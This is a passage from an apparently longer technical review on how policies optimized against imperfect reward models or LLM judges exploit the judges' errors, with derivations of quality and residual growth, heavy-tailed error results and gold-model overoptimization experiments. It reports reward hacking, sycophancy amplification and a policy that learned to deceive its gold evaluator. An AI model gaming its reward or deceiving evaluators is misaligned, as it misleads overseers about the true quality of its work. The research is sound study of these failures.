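The tests used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 in the role of the human rater. Even the probabilities used to compute the weights were unreliable. Two copies of the same policy should give weights of exactly one, but the computed weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual number. Smoothing the weights raised this figure above 80% for policies where it had been under 1%, yet the reweighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about as good as guessing.

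Generating new answers from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimate, which like AIPW adds a weighted error term, ranked 94.1% correctly, so the weighted term did not improve the ranking. But scoring new answers with a judge is still model-based evaluation, and it has the bias that Bastani and colleagues describe if the judge overrates the new policy's answers. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also collect trusted labels on a small sample of each new policy's answers and use them to estimate the policy's mean residual directly, without weights.

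## How optimization moves a policy toward overrated answers

Any gain in a policy's mean score is a gain in quality, residual or both, and we can calculate the split from the formula for the optimal policy. The split depends on how much quality and residual vary among the answers to a prompt, and on whether the judge tends to overrate the better answers or the worse ones.

### How fast quality and error grow

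Fix one prompt. Write r for the true quality of an answer (the q of earlier formulas) and e for its residual, so that the corrected score is s = r + e. Write λ for the reward weight 1/β, so that a larger λ means more optimization pressure. The optimal policy is then

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · s(y)) / Z(λ)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to λ gives

d/dλ log π_λ(y) = s(y) − mean score under π_λ

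As λ rises, an answer gains probability if it scores above the policy's current average and loses probability if it scores below. To find how the mean of any quantity f changes, multiply each answer's f by the change in that answer's probability and add up the products. The sum is a covariance:

d/dλ (mean of f) = Cov(f, s)

Putting first e and then r in place of f, and writing out s as r + e, gives the two rates:

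rate of mean residual = Var(e) + Cov(e, r)

rate of mean quality = Var(r) + Cov(e, r)

The variances and covariances are computed over the current policy's answers to this prompt. Averaging the rates over prompts gives the rates for the whole policy. The two rates add up to Var(s), which is never negative, so the mean score never falls as λ rises. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) concludes from the same identity that the gap between a proxy and the true value widens whenever the error covaries positively with the score.

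In the earlier length example, the residual changed by 0.5 points per standard deviation of length, so Var(e) was 0.25 on every prompt. Quality was unrelated to length. Because length was normally distributed, Var(e) stayed at 0.25 as the policy shifted, and the mean residual reached 2 · 0.25 = 0.5 at λ = 2.

Optimization also moves the policy away from the reference policy. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between the two grows at the rate λ · Var(s) as λ increases. If scores follow a bell curve, Var(s) stays constant and the divergence is λ² · Var(s)/2. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the residual has one of 0.5, and the two are independent. A developer who allows 2 nats of divergence can raise λ to about 1.8. The mean score rises by 2.24 points, of which 1.79 are quality and 0.45 are residual. With a perfect judge, the same divergence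 would raise quality by 2 points.

### Inflated scores with rising or falling quality

In that example the score overstates the gain, but the answers still get much better. Other outcomes are possible, depending on the covariance between the residual and quality.

| Judge | Var(r) | Var(e) | Cov(e, r) | Rate of mean quality | Rate of mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to quality | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | +1 | +0.25 |
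| Understates every difference in quality by half | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Strongly overrates poor answers | 0.25 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.15 | +0.6 |

The second judge is an exception to the claim that optimization inflates scores. It underrates good answers, so the policy's answers become more underrated as they improve. The regularized model behind the refugee assignments may have erred in the same way. A judge that is right on average at every score falls between overrating and underrating the policy's answers, because the mean residual's rate of change is zero when optimization starts.

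Quality falls only under the third judge. This requires Cov(e, r) to be below −Var(r), so each point of lost quality comes with, on average, more than one extra point of overrating. Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, the residuals must vary more than quality does. The condition may fail at the start of training and hold later. Once a policy produces mostly good answers, they differ little in quality, and the judge's errors may account for most of the remaining differences in score.

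Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach the same split by another route. They keep only answers that score above a threshold and ask what happens as the threshold rises. If quality and residual jointly follow a bell curve and quality varies more, then the share of the score that is true quality approaches

(Var(r) + Cov(e, r)) / (Var(r) + Var(e) + 2 · Cov(e, r))

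For the first judge in the table, this is 80%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case benign. Mean quality keeps rising even as the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers shrinks toward zero, which makes the judge look broken.

When mean quality first rises and then falls, it peaks where Cov(r, s) = 0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to find the best amount of optimization from a sample of answers with known quality. The paper also states that mean quality has at most one turning point as optimization pressure grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This is true when average quality, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once, but it isn't true in general. If answers alternate between good and bad as the score increases,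 mean quality can rise, fall and rise again.

### What an average correction leaves in place

Subtracting a constant from every score changes the mean of e but none of the variances or covariances, so both rates stay the same. On the audit data, subtracting a fitted length effect removes the part of the residual's variance that length explains. If length explains 30% of that variance, the other 70% remains. A developer who reports a mean residual of zero has measured where the curve starts but not its slope, which depends on how much the residuals vary among answers to the same prompt.

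Two theoretical results also feature the variance of the error. According to *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), the KL divergence between the policy that true quality would produce and the one that the judge produces is approximately λ² · Var(e)/2 when λ is small. For larger λ, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the regret, which is the loss from optimizing against the judge when one could have optimized against true quality. They measure it on the KL-regularized objective, with true quality in place of the score:

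regret ≤ (λ/2) · C · Var(e)

Here Var(e) is the variance of the residual over the distribution that the labelled answers came from. C, the coverage term, is the largest factor by which any policy on a path between the two optimal ones makes some answer more likely than it is under that distribution. The bound does not depend on the mean of e. A correction can make Var(e) small and still leave a large regret if C is large.

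### An error on 2% of answers

Suppose a judge overrates 2% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt by one point and underrates the rest by about 0.0204 points. The mean residual is zero, because 0.02 · 1 ≈ 0.98 · 0.0204, and the standard deviation is only 0.14 points. In an audit of 1,000 answers, about 20 would be overrated and the average residual would be close to zero.

Suppose first that all the answers are equally good. An overrated answer scores 1.0204 points more than the others, so at λ = 5 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by exp(5 · 1.0204), or about 164. The odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to 3.35, a probability of 77%. The mean residual rises from zero to 0.77 with no change in quality.

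If the overrated answers are also half a point worse than the others, they still score higher, but by only 0.52 points. If they are 1.5 points worse, they score lower even though the judge overrates them, and optimization removes them.

| True quality of the overrated answers | Their share at λ = 0 | At λ = 5 | At λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 2% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 points worse | 2% | 22% | 79% |
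| 1.5 points worse | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

In the middle row, quality falls by only about 0.1 points at λ = 5 and by about 0.4 points at λ = 10.

The mean residual grows unevenly. At the start, the variance of the residual is 0.02, so the mean grows by only 0.02 per unit of λ. At that rate, it would reach 0.1 at λ = 5. But the variance rises as overrated answers become more common, and it peaks at 0.26 when they make up half of the output. A developer who extrapolates from the variance on the audit distribution will therefore expect far too little inflation.

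Making the error rarer helps less than one might expect. If the overrated answers have a starting probability p and score m points above the rest, they reach half of the output at

λ = ln((1 − p)/p) / m

With p = 2%, the pressure needed to exploit the error is 3.8. With p at one in a million and the same one-point overrating, it is 13.8. The second error is 20,000 times rarer but takes only 3.6 times as much pressure to exploit, and an ordinary audit would almost certainly miss it.

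Best-of-n is less sensitive than the KL-regularized policy to the size of the score advantage. It chooses an overrated answer whenever one is among the candidates and outscores the others, by any margin. With n = 100, this happens 87% of the time in both of the first two rows, whereas the KL-regularized policy's rate at λ = 5 differs sharply between them.

In the example's first row at λ = 5, the variance on the audit distribution is 0.0204, but optimization makes the overrated answers 38.5 times as common. The regret bound is therefore 2.5 · 38.5 · 0.0204, or about 2 points. The actual regret is 0.5, all of it from the KL penalty, since the policy has moved 2.5 nats from the reference policy for no benefit.

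Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a similar situation with a real model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so they could calculate the optimal policy exactly, without training. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% of the time at λ = 4. Subtracting the judge's mean error from all its scores would have left the 37.7% unchanged.

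They then tried a more specific correction, sampling 256 of the model's own answers, labelling them, and replacing the judge's scores for those answers with the true ones. The error rate after optimization was still above 33%. About 97% of the draws were correct answers, so most of the overrated answers went unlabelled and kept their scores.

### Which answers gain probability

Optimization moves a policy to the answers with the highest r + e. Among equally good answers, those are the ones the judge overrates most. When answers differ in quality, a large residual is neither necessary nor sufficient for the policy to move to an answer, as the bottom row of the table shows.

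Quality can also fall because the judge underrates good answers. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are worth 8 points but score 6, and the other half are worth 7 and score 7. The judge overrates neither kind, but optimization shifts the policy toward the second. Mean quality falls from 7.5 toward 7, and the mean residual rises from −1 toward zero. An average correction would add one point to every score, so the second kind would count as overrated by a point, although optimization would shift the policy in the same way.

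Light optimization may also be a poor guide to heavy optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the total change in the mean of any quantity f:

mean of f under π_λ − mean of f under π₀ = Cov₀(f, exp(λ · s)) / Z(λ)

The subscript means the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. For best-of-n, the change is n · Cov₀(f, Uⁿ⁻¹), where U is the share of reference answers that score no higher than the given one. Both formulas weight the top scores more heavily as pressure rises. If f is 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the others, the trait becomes more common when the mean of exp(λ · s) is higher among answers with the trait than among those without it. At small λ, this happens when answers with the trait have the higher mean score. Shapira and colleagues note that at larger λ, a few very high scores can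 reverse the result.

Suppose that answers agreeing with a user's mistake score −0.1 in 95% of cases and +1 in the other 5%, while answers that correct the user always score zero. The agreeing answers average −0.045, so at λ = 0.5 they become slightly less common. At λ = 5, the mean of exp(λ · s) is about 8 for the agreeing answers and 1 for the others. If the two kinds were equally common before optimization, agreeing answers would now make up 89% of the output. In a pilot run at λ = 0.5, optimization would have appeared to reduce the problem.

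### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Even purely random errors inflate the score of a selected answer. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average.

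When answers differ in quality, part of the top-scoring answer's lead reflects higher quality. If quality and error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring answer leads the average score by 1.46 points among four answers and by 2.5 points among 16. Half of the lead is quality in both cases. Selecting from more answers therefore increases both the winner's quality and the amount by which the judge overrates it.

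*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This kind of error comes from the choice of questions, so using more questions reduces it.

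Much of a judge's residual doesn't shrink this way. A judge biased toward a confident tone will overrate the same confident answer every time. A generative judge may also give the same answer different verdicts between runs, and this part of the residual does behave like noise. Best-of-n can pick an answer because of one verdict that happened to be favorable. In reinforcement learning, this noise averages out over many verdicts, and the optimal policy depends only on each answer's mean score.

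The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four forms of the law. The regressional form is selection on noise, as above. The extremal form arises when optimization leaves the range in which score and quality were related. The paper compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. In terms of the two rates, the regressional form happens even if the variances and covariances stay as they were under the reference policy, while the extremal form happens because they change. Bastani and colleagues' dose example was extremal, since the fitted line was nearly perfect up to the dose where the outcome collapsed.

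Khalaf and colleagues built a judge with an extremal fault. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the score equal to quality, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. As n grew, the quality of the answers chosen by best-of-n first improved and then declined.

The causal form occurs when score and quality are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer ones that are no more informative. In the adversarial form, the policy manipulates the judge. The paper's models were too weak to do this, and it warns that its findings may not apply to models that can.

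### Errors with heavy tails

The quality left after strong optimization also depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

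In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extend this to language models with a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

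The proof works by raising the probability of very rare answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds at least 10 points to the mean score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The developer can get the same 10 points with less divergence by making even higher scores more likely. Scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the enormous scores are errors, mean quality hardly changes, because the policy answers as before in all but one case in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. When scores are distributed this way, the mean of exp(λ · s) is infinite for every positive λ, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum.

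With light tails, going further out doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain. If the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), adding 10 points in this way takes close to 10 nats however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then mean quality grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero. This result depends heavily on independence. The factor exp(λ · s) splits into exp(λ · r) and exp(λ · e), and when quality and error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. At any given λ, the policy's answers are therefore as good as they would be with a perfect judge, and the errors only move the policy further from the reference policy.

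Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for a developer who keeps only answers above a score threshold. As the threshold rises, mean quality returns to its starting value if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, and grows without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail. Both results again assume that error and quality are independent.

Training may not find the catastrophic policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on the course of training. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors have light tails too. They then searched for high-scoring token strings and found one that the Starling 7B-alpha reward model scored at 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical answers. The reference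 policy would write that string with a probability of about exp(−1340). Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by 0.02 points. The optimal policy would need a λ of at least 700 to favor the string, so a normal amount of optimization would not exploit this error.

Still, experiments have found that quality falls when developers optimize hard against a reward model. If the errors are light-tailed, the independence assumption must be wrong, which Kwa and colleagues consider the likely explanation. Majka and El-Mhamdi show how severe the effect of dependence can be, using a model in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers. Quality in the model averages 1 and can't go below zero, but in one version, keeping only answers that score above 20 lowers the average to about 0.0025. Quality falls faster in this model when the errors have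 a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect if errors were independent of quality.

### Errors that average zero at every level of quality

One might hope to rule out such dependence with a stricter correction, one that makes the judge right on average among answers of each quality level. Cov(e, r) would then start at zero, and quality would at first rise as fast as with a perfect judge. But strong optimization also responds to the spread of the errors. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives a formula that separates the two effects. In the present notation, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of quality level r by a factor proportional to

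exp(λ · r) · m(r)

where m(r) is the mean of exp(λ · e) over the reference policy's answers of that quality. If the errors at a level follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance v, then m(r) = exp(λ² · v/2). Answers at that level gain as much probability as if they were better by λ · v/2 points. At λ = 2, errors with a standard deviation of 2 points are worth 4 points of quality.

Kwa and colleagues give an example with the threshold method. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and all other answers are scored accurately. As the threshold rises, nearly every answer above it comes from the noisy middle range, because mediocre answers with a large positive error are far more common than outstanding answers. The mean quality of the answers above the threshold approaches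 1, because answers at the top of the noisy range need the smallest error to pass. Kwa and colleagues conclude instead that it returns to its starting value of 0. The uneven error thus limits the gain in quality to 1, while an accurate judge would set no limit. If the noisy range ended at 0, the whole gain would disappear.

The result is worse if the judge scores bad answers noisily. Suppose the noisy range runs from −2 to −1, with everything else unchanged. Under the KL-regularized optimum, mean quality rises from 0 to 0.72 at λ = 1, then falls to −0.60 at λ = 2 and −1.2 at λ = 3. At λ = 3, almost all of the policy's answers are bad ones that the judge overrates. Correcting the judge's average error at each level of quality would change nothing, because those averages are already zero.

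## What happens when an uncorrected judge is optimized hard

How fast quality falls under optimization depends on how a judge's errors are distributed, and for real judges researchers have to measure the decline by experiment. They need true quality scores for more answers than people could rate at a reasonable cost, so they have mostly used a second, stronger model instead of human raters. The judges in these experiments were not corrected for length or any other feature, so the results are a baseline that a corrected judge should improve on.

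### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the design that later studies copied. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, stood in for human raters, and its score, the gold score, counted as true quality. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better one in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and used them as judges. The gold model is larger than the judges because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for any judge to capture fully.

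They then optimized a policy against each judge, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The judge's score and the gold score both rose at first. With more optimization, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

Two simple curves fit the average gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. Then

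gold score after best-of-n = d · (a − b · d)

gold score after reinforcement learning = d · (a − b · log d)

The reference policy's average gold score is zero. The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the method and the judge. The square root matches the earlier calculations, where the mean score grew in proportion to √KL if scores followed a bell curve. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1 point, at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, or 9 nats, the gold score falls to 0.75. The decline is more gradual in reinforcement learning because log d grows more slowly than d.

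Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small distances.

Results for single prompts are much less regular than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the judge preferred "A sponge" among the first 10 answers (gold score 0.48), a sentence about a tornado among the first 100 (−0.34), and an answer about a pothole among 30,000 (0.55). The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it rated the pothole answer above "A sponge".

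### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Normally distributed noise unrelated to quality can't by itself make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients differently. They attribute the gap between the two scores' initial slopes to selection on noise. They attribute b mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy produces answers outside the range on which the judge was trained.

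This is an interpretation of the curves, since the two causes were not measured separately. In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the reference policy, as did the judge's training pairs, so an answer can be poorly represented in the training data only because the policy rarely produces it. If one in 10,000 of the policy's answers is of a certain kind, a best-of-60,000 sample will almost certainly include one, while the training data may contain hardly any on similar prompts.

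### Judge size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger judges were more robust to optimization. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, while a hardly changed in reinforcement learning. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the judges, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

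A larger policy did not exploit the judge more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy because its answers were better to begin with. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both.

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths and compared policies at equal distances from the reference policy. With a penalty, the judge's score at a given distance was higher but the gold score was the same, so the additional score was all residual. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving as far, which was equivalent to ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges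 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that a KL penalty did not prevent the eventual decline.

A strong penalty can also reduce quality. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories and varied the penalty coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002. The best gold rating, on the Elo scale used in chess, rose from 357 with the strongest penalty to 1122 with the weakest. Over this range, the policies had not reached the point where more optimization does harm.

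A safe distance for one method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same gain. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' gold scores were more alike at equal judge scores than at equal KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model also deteriorate at large distances.

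### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and can move K nats from a reference policy that chooses without regard to quality. No policy can then raise mean quality by more than

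σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof uses a standard inequality for KL divergence to show that the gain is at most K/t + t · σ²/2 for every positive t. The t that minimizes this bound gives a limit of σ · √(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 2, the limit is 2 points, the same gain that a perfect judge achieved in the earlier bell-curve example.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant answers. The largest of m draws from a bell curve averages at most σ · √(2 · log m) above the mean.

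Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should be about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, each additional nat of budget requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

The formula is a ceiling, so it implies that gains level off but not that quality falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal judge that scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. This judge still overrates some answers and underrates others. But a policy that chooses using the same comparisons has no information about which answers are overrated, so its mean score equals its mean quality however hard the developer optimizes. Exploitation therefore requires both that the residuals vary and that the scores be too high on average for the answers they lead the policy to choose.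 Trained reward models only approximate the ideal judge, which could explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each judge, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization. With the smallest judge and best-of-n, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting the answers by the exponentiated score, as in the KL-regularized optimum, gave nearly the same results.

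The evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. A line in log M, without the square root, fit the smallest judge's peaks almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. The square root fit significantly better for the larger judges with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the benefit may come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons. They used no human labels and trained no policy.

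### Equally accurate judges, different policies

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set that it ranks correctly. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization. They found weak evidence for this, but later experiments cast doubt on it.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as judges. They measured the gain in gold score from optimizing against a judge as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself. The rank correlation between this fraction and the judge's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement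 learning algorithm. Accuracy was informative, but judges with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Under heavy best-of-n, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, they fell with nearly every judge, including judges about as accurate as those in the first case.

One reason is that accuracy gives every pair in the test set the same weight, while a heavily optimized policy mostly produces high-ranking answers. The most predictive test pairs for PPO compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one, whereas those for best-of-n, which applied less optimization pressure, compared a middling answer with a poor one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that comparing a judge's mean score with the gold mean misses the disagreements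 that affect optimization most, which are those among high-scoring answers.

A judge's accuracy predicts the results of optimization better when optimization is light. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between the accuracy of 113 reward models and their best-of-16 results on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In PPO runs with 17 of the models, reasonably accurate judges produced about equally good policies, except for judges built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Policies trained against those judges did much worse, even when the judges' accuracy was among the highest.

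Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a judge gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. In their main experiment, the variance of the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. These figures come from a handful of judges, including one deliberately built to be accurate but give nearly equal scores, and they describe the start of training. With longer training against the less accurate judges, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal.

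Language-model judges show the same discrepancy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. A version of one reasoning judge from partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. However, the gold model was a direct judge too, and may have favored policies trained by direct judges. When a different model compared samples from two of the settings, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases.

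Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a different gold model. Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually lost gold score, though larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak. Policies trained against the main reasoning judges kept gaining gold score. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold model, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion reached 85.9, so anyone choosing by agreement would have picked the wrong judge. But the researchers read the answers of a policy trained against the reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the gold model too. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a falling score is of decline, because the policy may have found errors that the judge and the gold model share.

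### The four premises in these experiments

If we treat the gold score as true quality, the gold-model experiments support all four premises of the argument. The gap between the two scores widened under best-of-n, which shows that residuals varied among the reference policy's answers and that selection favored the overrated ones. The gold score eventually fell, which shows harm. This last premise is the least general, because the gold score hardly fell in some of Wen and colleagues' pairings.

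Most of these studies report averages over many prompts, so they don't show which kinds of answer the judge overrates. An exception is *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), who trained policies on mathematics problems against language-model judges that accept certain worthless answers as correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. Policies came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the kind of worthless answer they exploited first was always the one with the highest product of these two rates. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only 6 of the 12 runs.

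The original policy almost never produced worthless answers that the judge accepts, and in the control runs it did not learn to exploit them within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to plant such answers in the policy's earlier training data to observe any exploitation. Even then, it occurred only on hard problems, where such an answer is often the only one in its group to receive a reward.

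Subtracting a judge's mean error has no effect on optimization, so the curves Gao and colleagues fitted also apply to a judge with only that correction. The curves can't predict the effect of a length correction, because Gao and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap came from length.

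## Experiments that optimized a corrected score

Suppose a developer corrects a judge for length, trains a policy against the corrected score and gets worse answers. The policy may have exploited the remaining length bias, for example by padding its answers to prompts where the judge still overrates long ones. It may have started exploiting a bias the correction didn't address, such as a preference for confident answers. Or the correction may have been too strong, so that the judge now underrates long answers and the policy leaves out things readers need.

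Padding and false confidence both exploit errors that the correction left, so either would support the claim under test. An overly strong correction would not, because it introduces a new average error, and the claim concerns corrections that are right on average. But a correction that is right on average can still be too strong for some answers and too weak for others. A policy that moves toward the answers that remain overrated is exploiting an error the correction left.

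In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) classify corrections by comparing a policy trained against the corrected judge with one trained against the original. They call the result bias substitution if true quality doesn't improve and some untargeted bias changes, and overcorrection if true quality falls and no untargeted bias changes. Their scheme has no separate category for exploiting whatever targeted bias the correction leaves, so a policy that did only that, and lost quality, would count as overcorrection.

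### A critic that underrates long solutions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a policy on mathematics problems with a critic as its only source of reward. The critic is a network that reads a complete or partial solution and predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct. Critics normally only assist reinforcement learning, while a program that checks answers against a key supplies the reward. Li and colleagues first trained a critic in this usual way, on about 560,000 checked solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then stopped updating it and used its prediction as the score. True quality is the checking program's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

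Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the critic scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time. But it marked solutions down for length, the opposite of the usual bias. Correct solutions averaged 0.92 when short and 0.61 when long, and incorrect ones averaged 0.37 when short and 0.17 when long.

Long solutions were also more often wrong. Accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth of the sample to 14% among solutions that reached the token limit. To keep this genuine signal, Li and colleagues used the checked answers to estimate the length trend separately for correct and incorrect solutions. They sorted 512 solutions into ten groups by length and subtracted from each score the following offset for its group:

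½ · [(mean score of the group's correct solutions − mean score of all correct solutions) + (the same difference for incorrect solutions)]

A single offset can't fit both correct and incorrect solutions, because the score fell more steeply with length among the correct ones. The averaged offset is therefore too small for correct solutions and too large for incorrect ones. In a larger sample of 16,384 solutions, the correction changed the correlation between score and length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. The corrected critic still tended to give shorter correct solutions higher scores, but it now tended to give longer incorrect solutions higher scores.

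This matches the pattern the argument requires, in which the correction's remaining errors cancel on average but have opposite signs in different kinds of answer. However, the correlations pool solutions to different problems. Part of them may arise because harder problems call for longer solutions, and a policy can't exploit that part.

### Four corrections of different strength

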